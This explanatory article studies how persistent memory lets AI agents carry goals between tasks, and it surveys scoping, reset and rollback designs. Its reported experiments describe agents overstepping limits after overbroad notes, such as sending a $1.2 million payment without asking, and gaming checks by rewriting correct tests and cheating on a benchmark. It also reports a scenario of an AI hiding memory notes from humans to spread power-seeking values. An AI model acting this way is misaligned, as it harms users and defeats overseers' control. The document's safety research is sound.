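# Scoped, resettable and inspectable memory as a way to let AI agents keep knowledge without enduring goals

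## How agents carry knowledge and goals from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, so that it can act over many steps. Developers increasingly give these agents a memory that outlasts a single task. The agent keeps notes on a code base, a customer or a line of research, and reads them when the next task begins. The notes save a good deal of repeated work, but they may also let an aim from one task keep influencing the agent in later tasks, where nobody asked for it. Scoped, resettable and inspectable memory is a set of design proposals meant to keep the knowledge and drop the lasting aims.

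### The model, the session and the memory store

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these do not ordinarily change while people use it. Information the model receives during a job stays in its context window, the text it processes each time it produces more output. A session is one continuous run with a single context. When the session ends, the context disappears, and the next session starts with only the same weights.

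A lack of memory between sessions hardly matters for a one-off question, but it does for longer work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of an assistant that debugs a large code base over a week of sessions. Without memory, the assistant has to relearn the code's layout each session, and it may well retry a fix that broke the build a few days earlier.

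A memory store fills this gap by keeping information outside the weights for later sessions to load. In many products it is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the developer documentation for the memory feature of the company's Claude models, describes how the model uses such a folder. The model first requests a listing of the folder from the developer's application, which holds the files. It then requests a file that looks relevant, and the file's text is added to the context. As it works, the model can have the application create, edit or delete files, which a later session can then open. Whenever a developer turns the feature on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to check the folder first, record progress, and assume that the context could be lost at any moment, so the agent is following an instruction when it leaves notes for later sessions.

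Products differ in how the notes are written. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write some memory files by hand and the model writes others as it works. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own index, whichever comes first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes its notes in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then condenses it into local files.

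Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put the arrangement in a compact form. At each step the agent chooses an action

a = π(o, m, Q),

where o is what the agent observes, m is what it has retrieved from memory, and Q is the task specification, which stays fixed for the length of a task. Three operations govern the store behind m. Formation turns the products of the work (tool outputs, reasoning, partial plans) into candidate memories. Evolution merges the candidates into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what has little use. Retrieval selects the part that bears on the present step. If one folds the observation and the task together into a "situation" s, the agent becomes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action:

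π(action | situation, memory), or π(a | s, m).

With the weights fixed, the agent's policy π is the same in every session. Knowledge and goals can carry over only through the memory m and through traces the agent has left in the world, such as code it edited, which return as part of the state s.

The notation also shows how an aim can outlast its task. The user sets the goal, Q, anew for every task, but an aim that gets into m is still there after Q has changed. Q and m are both text and reach the model in the same context window, where nothing reliably separates a claim about the world from an aim. Claude Code even delivers the hand-written memory file as a user message, the channel through which requests arrive, and Anthropic describes its memory files as "context, not enforced configuration".

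### What agents store

Suppose that one coding agent works on the same project for several weeks. Its store might come to hold notes of five kinds.

| Kind of content | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | The API tests need a local Redis instance (a database server). |
| Past episode | Upgrading the date library on Friday crashed the build. |
| Procedure | To release: run the tests, raise the version number, tag the commit. |
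| Preference | Use pnpm, not npm, to install packages. |
| Plan | Login page finished. Next: password reset, then data export. |

Anthropic's documentation lists the Redis fact and the pnpm preference together as things a user might ask Claude Code to remember, and both go into the same store. Claude Code labels its own notes "user", "feedback", "project" or "reference", but these labels don't separate knowledge from aims. A "project" note, for example, may record a deadline, a past decision or work still under way. OpenAI's list of what Codex remembers similarly mixes preferences, workflows, conventions and known pitfalls. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends storing plans in a progress log and a feature checklist that the agent reads at the start of each session.

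The notes are harder to sort than the table suggests. "Use pnpm" is both a fact about the user and an instruction, and a procedure has a purpose built into it. Even an agent that stored only facts might not keep the same goals, since new beliefs can change what an agent pursues, as the alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued.

### When a goal counts as enduring

An enduring goal is an aim that goes on steering behaviour after the task in which it arose has ended. One can test for this without settling whether language models have goals in any deeper sense. Give the agent the same new task in many fresh sessions, load the memory in half of them, and compare what it does. For an aim g, the degree of goal persistence is

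P(action serving g | s, m) − P(action serving g | s, no memory),

averaged over situations s that give no reason of their own to pursue g. The last condition matters. A note that a server often fails will change behaviour too, because the agent retries more, but there the new task supplies the motive and the note only supplies information.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons of this kind in *The Memory Trap*. In one, a scripted user asked the agent to prioritise speed during a routine coding chore, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task in which speed was not the priority. A judge model classed 77 to 99% of the notes as standing goals, depending on which model wrote them, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the original chore. With such notes in memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to ask the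 user in just over half of the episodes where it should have asked, compared with less than 1% without memory. No one had planted a bad goal; the agent had saved a reasonable request without recording that it applied only to the original chore.

The comparison cannot detect an aim that training put into the weights, because that aim affects both sets of sessions and so cancels out of the difference between them.

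Persistence is easily confused with goal drift, the movement of an agent's behaviour away from the goal it was given, but drift needs no memory store and can happen within one session. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. They gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the portfolio's carbon emissions, and then a stream of news and emails that pressured it to pursue profit. The drift score was the share of the budget that went to goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the share in the run under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best held almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (units of text, mostly words or parts of words) when the instructions were emphatic.

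Newer models do better. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Inherited Goal Drift*, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal through 30 steps of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. But many of the same models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. They could see the right goal, but often followed GPT-4o-mini's earlier behavior instead. This matters for memory because a store of past episodes is also a record of earlier behavior.

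Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would drop an old goal when given a new one. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote its instructions to demand low emissions but left the earlier conversation in place. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Their behaviour was both drift from the new instruction and persistence of the old goal. Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of a similar process, "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means to its goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective.

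This leaves designers with an awkward trade-off, because memory is also a standard way to keep agents from drifting off their goals. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, lists goal consistency among the reasons developers built agent memory, since a stored high-level goal keeps the agent on track. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) treats "goal persistence" as a strength, meaning the ability to hold an objective until it is completed, revised or expires. The enduring goals that cause concern are those that should have expired but did not. This does not depend on how long the work takes. *Artificial Id* (2026), a proposal for agents with an adaptive drive of their own, distinguishes long-horizon agents from persistent operation. A long-horizon agent may pursue one supplied objective for days and then stop. In persistent operation, state relevant to the agent's drive survives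 the end of the task and influences what the agent does next.

### How memory could join separate sessions into one agent

Without a memory store, an unwanted aim usually ends with the session in which it arose, which protects later sessions from it. A store removes that protection because an agent can save the aim and retrieve it later. If the agent lacks the tool or permission to act on the aim today, it could still do so in a later session that has both.

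Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a goal could persist in memory until an agent was able to act on it. They used a prompt to give an agent a misaligned goal in a session where it could not carry the goal out. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then loaded the first agent's memory in a session where it could. In 58% of runs, the first agent wrote the goal down and the second acted on it. The figure was 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, with no explicit goal, and zero when the researchers removed the misaligned goal from the first agent's prompt. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. The experiment shows that memory can carry a misaligned goal from one agent to another, but it cannot show how often an agent would come to have such a goal, since the researchers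 supplied it.

An agent's propensities may also shift gradually as its memory builds up. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* describes this happening to a hypothetical "Agent-0", which needs long-term memory to learn new research topics over months.

Why should the aims that build up be bad ones? Alex Mallen gave an answer in 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation; "memetic" spread is the passing of an idea from one running copy of a model, or instance, to another). The argument is one about selection:

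1. A model that behaves well in testing may still, in a few of the many situations it meets in use, form an aim that its developers would reject.
2. Some such aims end with the task. Others concern the long run, and their success depends on what later instances do.
3. A long-run aim gives the instance that holds it a reason to bring later instances round to the same aim, for example by leaving them a note. An aim that ends with the task gives no such reason.
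4. Long-run aims that favour gaining influence are therefore more likely than others to reach the store, and an instance that picks one up has the same reason to preserve it and pass it on. A rare disposition can become a common one.
5. Many aims of this sort are dangerous, because they favour gaining influence over the people who are supposed to be in charge.

Mallen gives the example of an AI that, in some contexts, objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually responds in small, local ways, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, to make later instances care more about the issue. It doesn't tell the company because it expects the company to refuse on grounds of cost. Over many sessions, the concern might grow into a value strong enough to motivate the AI to seek power, for example by secretly poisoning the training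 data for future models. Mallen grants that the original motive could be justifiable. Auditors would have trouble catching this process before release because they can fill a test store with invented memories but cannot easily reproduce months of selection over which memories survive.

Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear concrete example. Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, is firmer. It describes ambitious long-term goals as "sticky" and calls spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. It still considers this outcome quite unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable, too easily noticed and too poor at long-term planning. It cites the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself MechaHitler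 on X as a precedent for traits spreading during use.

Step 4 is the weakest step. In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* at the Alignment Forum, a reader objected that selection among text notes is weaker than selection in training, so if training has not produced a power-seeking model, adding notes to a model with fixed weights probably will not either. The reader also expected memories that favor long-term plans to lose out to ones that bring quick results, so that sloppy work and cheating on tests would spread well before any attempt to gain power. Mallen replied that deployment differs from training in an important way because the work is not thrown away afterwards. An instance on a real project can affect that project through its successors, which makes long-term thinking more natural.

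The limited evidence so far leans towards the reader's view. The speed notes that Liang and colleagues collected contain habits of careless checking but no ambitious goals. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six an ideology, which then spread to the others' memory files. A devotion to whales spread more readily than a belief in AI supremacy, and a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. These findings suggest that mundane goals will be the first to endure, but they do not refute Mallen, whose argument concerns more capable models with richer memories.

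Besides memetic spread, continual learning (lasting improvement during deployment through stored notes or changes to the weights) could alter an agent's goals in two other ways. The first is a loss of control over how the agent generalises. Developers choose the tasks on which they train a model and can remove those that reward bad conduct, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and an agent might change in a similar way. The second is value systematisation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. An agent that meets conflicting goals may reason its way to a general principle, which it can now save instead of losing it when the session ends. The three routes can also reinforce one another.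 For example, an agent might pick up a habit on the job, reason it into a principle and pass that principle on through a shared store.

How much this should worry a developer depends on the kind of memory. Updates are bounded if there is a limit to how far they can move the agent from the version that evaluators tested, and unbounded otherwise. They are legible if people can read them, as with plain text, and opaque if they consist of numerical vectors or weight changes. Memory may belong to one instance or be shared by many, in which case one bad entry reaches all of them. These are matters of degree. Claude Code's notes, which consist of a capped index and some text files for each project on one machine, are towards the safe end on boundedness and legibility and somewhere in the middle on sharing. A vector store that all of a company's agents write to and no person can read would be near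 the other end.

### Four proposals

Four design proposals follow from this picture, and all of them change the memory m but not the weights. Scoping limits each memory to the task or kind of situation it came from, so that m doesn't include it elsewhere. Resetting deletes the store at intervals, or rolls it back to an earlier saved version, so that the agent starts again from a known m. A factual store holds only claims about the world, not aims, preferences or plans. Legible memory keeps m in a form that people can read, correct and delete.

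## Limiting each memory to the task it came from

Scoping rests on the assumption that most of what an agent learns on a task is useful mainly for that task. The developer gives each task or project its own memory store, lets the agent load it only during that work, and closes it when the work is finished. If an unwanted aim has got into the notes, it stays in that store and doesn't carry over to other work, even if nobody noticed it.

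### How a scoped store works

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a service that developers can use in this way:

1. The developer creates a store, gives it a name and a description, and may fill it with reference material before any agent runs.
2. At the start of a session, the developer chooses which stores to attach, up to a maximum of eight. Nobody can add or remove a store while the session is running.
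3. Each attached store appears as a folder in the session's sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent works. The developer marks it read-only or read-write, and the file system rejects any attempt to write to a read-only store.
4. The agent reads and writes notes with its ordinary file tools. Later sessions see the changes only if the developer attaches the same store to them.
5. When the work is over, the developer deletes the store or archives it. An archived store is permanently read-only, and no new session can attach it.

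Step 2 makes this an enforced scope, meaning the software does not load the memory outside its task, whatever the notes contain. A stated scope is a limit written in the memory itself, such as "for this clean-up only", which the model has to read and follow. In the policy π(a | s, m), an enforced scope removes the note from m outside its task, while a stated scope leaves it in m and relies on π to follow the limit.

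Many systems use both enforced limits and written instructions. Anthropic's service enforces which store is attached, but the developer can also add up to 4,096 characters of instructions on how to use it, which are not enforced. Claude Code offers a similar choice for hand-written rules. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a developer can tie a rule to a pattern of file paths, and the software then loads it only when the agent reads a matching file. If the developer instead put the rule in the main memory file, beginning with "when you edit the API", it would load in every session.

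A memory's stated scope can include conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it, as in the design that *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes for teams of agents. After an agent uses a memory, a separate model call checks whether the situation fit those conditions. If it clearly did not, the call proposes a new condition for avoiding the memory. This can make the scope more accurate over time, but only after an agent has used the memory in the wrong situation.

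### Projects as the boundary in current products

Consumer products mostly limit memory by project, a folder of chats and files that the user sets up. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two settings. With project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on the user's saved memories or outside chats, and outside chats cannot draw on them. With default memory, chats in the project can also draw on saved memories. On Enterprise and Edu plans, this setting still keeps chats inside and outside the project separate. On other plans, they can draw on one another, unless the outside chat belongs to a project with project-only memory.

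Shared projects always use project-only memory, even after the owner has removed every collaborator. Users have to choose the setting separately for each private project because OpenAI offers no global switch, and a change can take a few hours to apply. Safety wasn't the main attraction when the feature arrived in August 2025. In *ChatGPT release notes*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as a way to control which old conversations the model takes into account.

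Anthropic's Claude apps now separate project memory less strictly than they used to. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside them. According to the newer *How can I create and manage projects?*, Claude uses a project's memory alongside the user's general memory, and chats outside the project can refer to what the project saved. Memory from one project does not enter another directly, but an aim could perhaps pass between them if a general chat picks it up from one project and saves it to the general memory, which the other project then loads. Users who want full separation have to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

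Claude Code treats each git repository, the version-controlled folder that holds the code, as one project. All working copies and subfolders of a repository share one directory of notes, though a user's personal rules apply in every project on the machine. The last step of scoping would be to delete the notes when the project ends, but by default Claude Code keeps them until a person or the agent removes them. Only old session transcripts, not memory files, are deleted after a set period.

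All of these products separate memory by project, but tasks within a project share one memory. In *NeuSymMS* (2026), a research system, software assigns each fact to a user, one agent or one workflow, and puts only the facts about the user into the model's prompt. This keeps details from a stranger's résumé out of the user's profile, but it does little to prevent lasting goals, because the user's "enduring preferences" go into every prompt.

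### How a memory comes to apply too widely

Liang and colleagues give a way to say exactly what goes wrong when a note outgrows its task. They distinguish three sets of situations:

- sc(H), those in which the lesson of the original interaction H is warranted;
- sc(m), those that the wording of the memory m covers;
- sc_π(m), those in which the agent π actually acts on the memory.

An agent overgeneralises at writing when its note covers situations that the history does not support, so sc(m) \ sc(H) is not empty. For instance, the user says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a clean-up, and the agent writes down that it should not ask for confirmation before taking actions. The agent overgeneralises at reading when it acts on the memory in a situation x outside both sc(m) and sc(H), which can happen even if the note is accurate. Using a raw transcript of the original session as the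 memory can separate the two errors. A transcript has the same scope as the history it records, sc(m) = sc(H), so any unwarranted action it causes must come from reading.

*Operative Contexts* distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that guides an agent's behaviour. It uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where wrongly scoped information enters the operative context and the user can't see that it has.

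Liang and colleagues work through a minimal example. Let c₀ be the context in which the user gave permission. Acting without asking is fine in c₀ and harmful everywhere else. The agent can write one of two notes:

m_full = (act, c₀)  or  m_gist = (act, ·).

The full note, m_full, includes the condition that the gist, m_gist, omits. An agent that follows its notes exactly takes no harmful actions with m_full, but with m_gist it takes them at a rate of P(x ≠ c₀), the share of tasks outside the original context.

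Suppose that 80 of an agent's next 100 tasks are clean-ups like the first one and 20 are something else. The agent takes no harmful actions if it keeps the full note, but 20 if it keeps only the gist, even though the action it remembered was correct. Now suppose that the agent also overgeneralises when it reads its notes, and applies the full note to 30% of the tasks where it doesn't belong. It then takes 6 harmful actions with the full note.

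Enforced scope adds one more factor to this arithmetic. Let ℓ be the share of outside tasks in which the software loads the note, and r the share of those in which the agent then acts on it. The rate of harmful actions is

P(x ≠ c₀) × ℓ × r.

Better wording can only lower r, while enforced scope lowers ℓ. If the software wrongly loads the gist for one in ten outside tasks, 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 2% of the agent's actions are harmful, compared with 6% with a well-worded note and no enforcement. Using both protections lowers this to 0.6%.

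### What agents do with an out-of-scope note

Liang and colleagues always loaded the memory in their experiments, so ℓ was 1, and they gave the agents only tasks outside the memory's scope. They therefore measured something close to r.

The experiment began with 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old TODO file or revoking an unused development token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user dismissed the question in one of six ways, and the agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. A fresh session then loaded the note before one of 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios. In 200 of them, half from coding and half from everyday life, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have exposed the problem. A judge model rated the stakes of the chores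 at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the scenarios at 9. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes in memory, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of scenarios. One of Sonnet's notes came from deleting some benchmark results. With that note in memory, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in 10 out of 10 attempts, but never did so without the note. The same note led it to cancel a home-care visit for a woman who was due to get her glaucoma drops, also in 10 out of 10 attempts. Although the notes came only from coding tasks, they were about as harmful in everyday scenarios as in coding ones.

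Newer models did better, as the averages over the 200 scenarios with a user show:

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Much of the problem arose when the notes were written. Liang and colleagues used a judge model to rate the breadth of each instruction and the resulting note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by two levels on average. The notes about prioritising speed, most of them standing goals, also made agents skip safety checks that no user had waived. In coding scenarios with an optional check, Sonnet 4.6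 acted unsafely in 72% of episodes with such a note, slightly more than the 66% with explicit permission not to ask.

Models can also write overbroad notes when no user preferences are involved. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives a case from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. A model merging past experiences wrote that tasks about changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire source or oven, although many such tasks call for cooling or freezing.

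The transcript results in the table suggest that a carefully worded note would help but not solve the problem. Transcripts preserve the whole original context, and in most cases they did less harm than notes. Even so, across all the scenario sets, they raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The worst cases were batch jobs, in which the agent applies a list of decisions marked as reviewed and one of them is wrong. Sonnet 4.6 failed about 83% of the time on these jobs with either a note or a transcript, and Liang and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

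Notes that read as narrow were only slightly safer than broad ones. Notes in the lower three levels of the scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for notes at the broadest level. This comparison doesn't quite test stated scope, because a note on the third level can still be broader than the instruction it was based on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 provides weak further evidence, since its unsafe actions rose in every set of scenarios even though only 15% of its permission notes contained a standing rule, compared with 69 to 94% for the Claude models.

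### Kindness, rigour and stale tests

Two further sets of experiments show the same failure with lessons about things other than permission. In one set, a user asked for kindness after a loss or setback, or for rigour after being harmed by lax feedback. The agent took a note, then had to judge unrelated work in a later session. After the requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of pairs when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21%. Opus 4.7, with a note about a user who had failed an exam, confirmed that 66/1326 equals 12/221 (it is 11/221). After the requests for rigour, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

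The other set concerned software tests. In ten sessions, the agent met an outdated test that failed on correct, locked code, so updating the test was the right repair. Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the failing test was correct and the locked code was a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of episodes, Sonnet 5 with its notes rewrote the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with raw transcripts. The notes raised the rate from 5% to 41% for Opus 4.8 and from 36% to 96% for GPT-5.6. A single repair session was enough to bring Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 above 50%. The agents mostly changed the expected value to match the faulty output, so a later fix to the code would make the test fail.

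The notes' effect also carried over to ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with its notes. The rate rose by 16 points for Sonnet 5 and 4 points for the older Sonnet 4.6. Within each family, the newer model's rate rose more. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the group, went from 18% to 19%, partly because runs that hit the 300-message limit counted as honest. Among the runs that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%.

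In one ImpossibleBench run, Opus 4.8 recognized the limit of its memory but later disregarded it. It began by observing, correctly, that the task was about Django (a web framework) and not the small repository in its notes. After its first, honest submission failed, it decided that the task matched its "recurring-task pattern exactly" and edited the test, which its instructions forbade.

### Leakage between domains in chat

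Chat assistants have a similar problem. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a set of stored memories about a user and then a question from another part of the user's life. A model failed a question if an irrelevant memory clearly distorted at least one of its three answers. The median model failed 53% of the questions, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Failures were most common, at 61%, when the memories were about education and formative experiences and the question was about health.

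These rates overstate what an ordinary user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. When they swapped the memories at random between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. They also did not test agents with tools. Agents may fare worse, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Similarity* that memories of a user's impatience can change the settings an agent passes to its tools.

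Telling the model to ignore memories by default reduced leakage but also suppressed useful personalisation. The best prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues found asked the model to sort memories as directly relevant, contextually relevant or irrelevant. The prompt states the scope, and the model works out afresh which memories fall within it for each question.

### What this implies for enforced scope

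None of these studies tested per-task stores directly, but the sessions without memory are a fair substitute, because an agent whose software withholds a note is in the same position as an agent that never had it. If enforcement were perfect, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions in the scenarios with a user would fall from 80% back to 0.5%, with the same model and notes. No change of wording in these experiments reduced the rate nearly as much.

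But this holds only if the boundary separates the task where the lesson arose from the task where it does harm. It probably would for the payment run and the care visit, since few people keep those in the same project as their scratch files. A developer could easily, however, delete a TODO file and change the production login settings in the same repository. Both tasks would then share a store, and Claude Code's boundary would not help.

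The software tests are a harder case. Liang and colleagues used identical requests and file names for the stale tests and the broken safeguards. The cases differed in whether the code or the test was right, which the agent could find out only by doing the work. Any software that chose memories based on the request would have loaded the note. Creating a new store for every session would have kept the note out, but then the agent would have carried nothing forward.

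### When software must decide whether two tasks are the same

People who attach stores by hand settle this question for the machine, but they are not very careful about it. Ten of the developers in *MemoSync* (2026), a study of how people manage coding agents' memory, described copying context documents into a new project with little revision. They assumed the agent would interpret the documents correctly, but it often behaved unexpectedly.

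Automatic systems have to infer the boundary between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on switching between unfinished tasks, includes a router that assigns each request to an existing task or opens a new one. The router uses the goal of the request, any task the user mentions, the file paths in use, and the names of repositories and pieces of code. When a task resumes, the system restores the history of that task and of any explicitly related one. Such a router can merge two tasks that should be separate, which carries an old aim into the new task, or split one task in two, which loses knowledge.

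Most memory systems don't identify tasks at all. They turn the request and each memory into vectors, q and v, and rank the memories by cosine similarity,

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖),

so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The top k go into the context. Zhang and colleagues point out that a memory can be similar to a request without being admissible, meaning appropriate and safe for the task at hand. A failure in their sense is a memory that ranks in the top k and is not admissible. A note about a medical condition might match a work email because the two share vocabulary.

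Raising the similarity threshold for retrieving memories reduces leakage between domains, but it also blocks useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. The system had in effect stopped using its memory. When a separate language model picked the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose only from 19% to 27%. This method hardly changed how often models deferred to a user's stored beliefs, perhaps because those beliefs are usually about the topic of the question.

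Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off by placing a small neural network between the store and the model. For each pair of request and memory, the network weakens the parts of the memory's vector that it associates with the wrong domain, outdated limits or unsafe context. In OpenClaw, a personal agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, this cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%, while the score on a test of recall from long conversations rose from 38.9 to 40.8. This is the most promising result for automatic scoping so far. However, the network compares a memory only with the request, and in the cases of broken safeguards the request contained no sign of the problem.

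Similarity search also misses memories it should retrieve. *Memorix* (2026) measured how much of the memory that related tasks should share reached all of them on the first attempt. The best existing system achieved 79%, and two others achieved 63% and 58%. An agent can search again, but that takes extra steps.

Neither people nor software can reliably place the boundary between tasks, so some proposals limit what a remembered permission can do once it has carried over into another task. Liang and colleagues suggest several such measures, none of which they have tested. The software would store each memory with its scope, and ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Models would be trained to record who gave a permission, for which task and on what occasion, and to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes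 are high.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a stricter limit for access rights. The software treats the user's requests in a session as a policy that applies only to that session and can reduce the agent's authority but never extend it. The survey notes that agents without lasting memory avoid gradually gaining permissions only because their permissions reset between tasks. With session-bound permissions, an agent could keep its note about the TODO file but would still need new approval to access the payment run.

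## Wiping memory or rolling it back at intervals

A reset clears everything in the memory store, much as a session-bound permission expires when its task ends. A clock or a counter can trigger it, so no person or program has to decide which tasks belong together, as scoping requires. A reset removes an unwanted aim even if nobody has noticed it, but it also removes the useful notes stored with it.

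### What each kind of reset removes

| Variant | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full wipe after each task | All notes | The weights and the finished work |
| Full wipe on a schedule | All notes since the last wipe | Everything, until the next wipe |
| Expiry of single entries | Notes that are old or out of use | Notes that are recent or in use |
| Rollback to a saved version | All changes since that version | Any aim the saved version already held |
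| Several independent stores | Nothing, but an aim reaches only one store | All notes, each in its own store |
| Some instances without memory | Nothing, but these instances load no notes | The store, for the other instances |

A full wipe works only if the developer finds every copy. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chat history. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't delete memories saved from it, and deleting a memory doesn't remove the same information from past chats. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* already recommends, as a security measure, that developers purge memory they no longer need, so that private data doesn't leak and old outputs don't resurface.

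Expiry is gentler, but the rule for what expires matters. When GitHub (2026) announced a memory feature for its coding assistant Copilot, every memory expired after 28 days. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot deletes an entry that has gone unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry. This suits facts, which Copilot checks against the code they cite, but it suits aims badly. A note not to ask for confirmation is relevant to nearly every task, so it could stay in use forever, while a fact about a release script that runs twice a year would disappear. Copilot does check that a user's preference still applies, but that check relies on the model's judgment.

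*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes letting memory entries fade instead of expiring on a set date. Its system, DREAM, gradually weakens suspicious entries and strengthens harmless ones. A team of agents using DREAM completed about 93% of its tasks while being attacked with malicious information. But DREAM is designed for poisoned entries, and an overbroad note that an agent wrote in good faith might not look suspicious.

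Rollback keeps more than a wipe does, but somebody has to know roughly when the aim entered memory. Anthropic's service saves an unchangeable version of a memory each time the memory changes. It has no restore command, so the developer has to fetch the old version and write its content back. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each memory came from. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that the service keeps versions for 30 days, and recent ones for longer. If an aim goes unnoticed for two months, the last version without it may already have been deleted.

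*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a partial rollback, in which the system keeps a permanent record of past episodes alongside its working notes and periodically corrects the notes against that record. This should help when a note has become broader than the events behind it, as with the permission to skip confirmation during a clean-up. It would help less if the recorded episodes showed bad behaviour, because the corrected notes would still reflect it.

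When a long session fills the context window, many agents summarise the context, a process called compaction. This discards most of the text but is not a reset. An engineering post by Anthropic contrasts compaction with a context reset, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit. Resets fixed this problem when compaction did not, but they used more tokens, added delay and made the software more complicated. Anthropic dropped the resets after the problem largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. The resets were meant to improve performance, and the handoff file listed the next steps, so a plan could carry over intact.

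*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how compaction affects an agent's manner of speaking. The researchers took 57 real coding sessions, copied the context at various points, and asked the copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat might now answer "Python". A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner, and the researchers compared them with replies given after meaningless filler of the same length. Across 169 compactions the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 that they had set in advance as equivalent to no effect. The experiment concerns style more than goals, and five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the overall drift. *Zombie Agents* (2026) similarly reports that neither truncation nor summarising reliably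 removes instructions that an attacker plants in memory.

### The oracle that forgets

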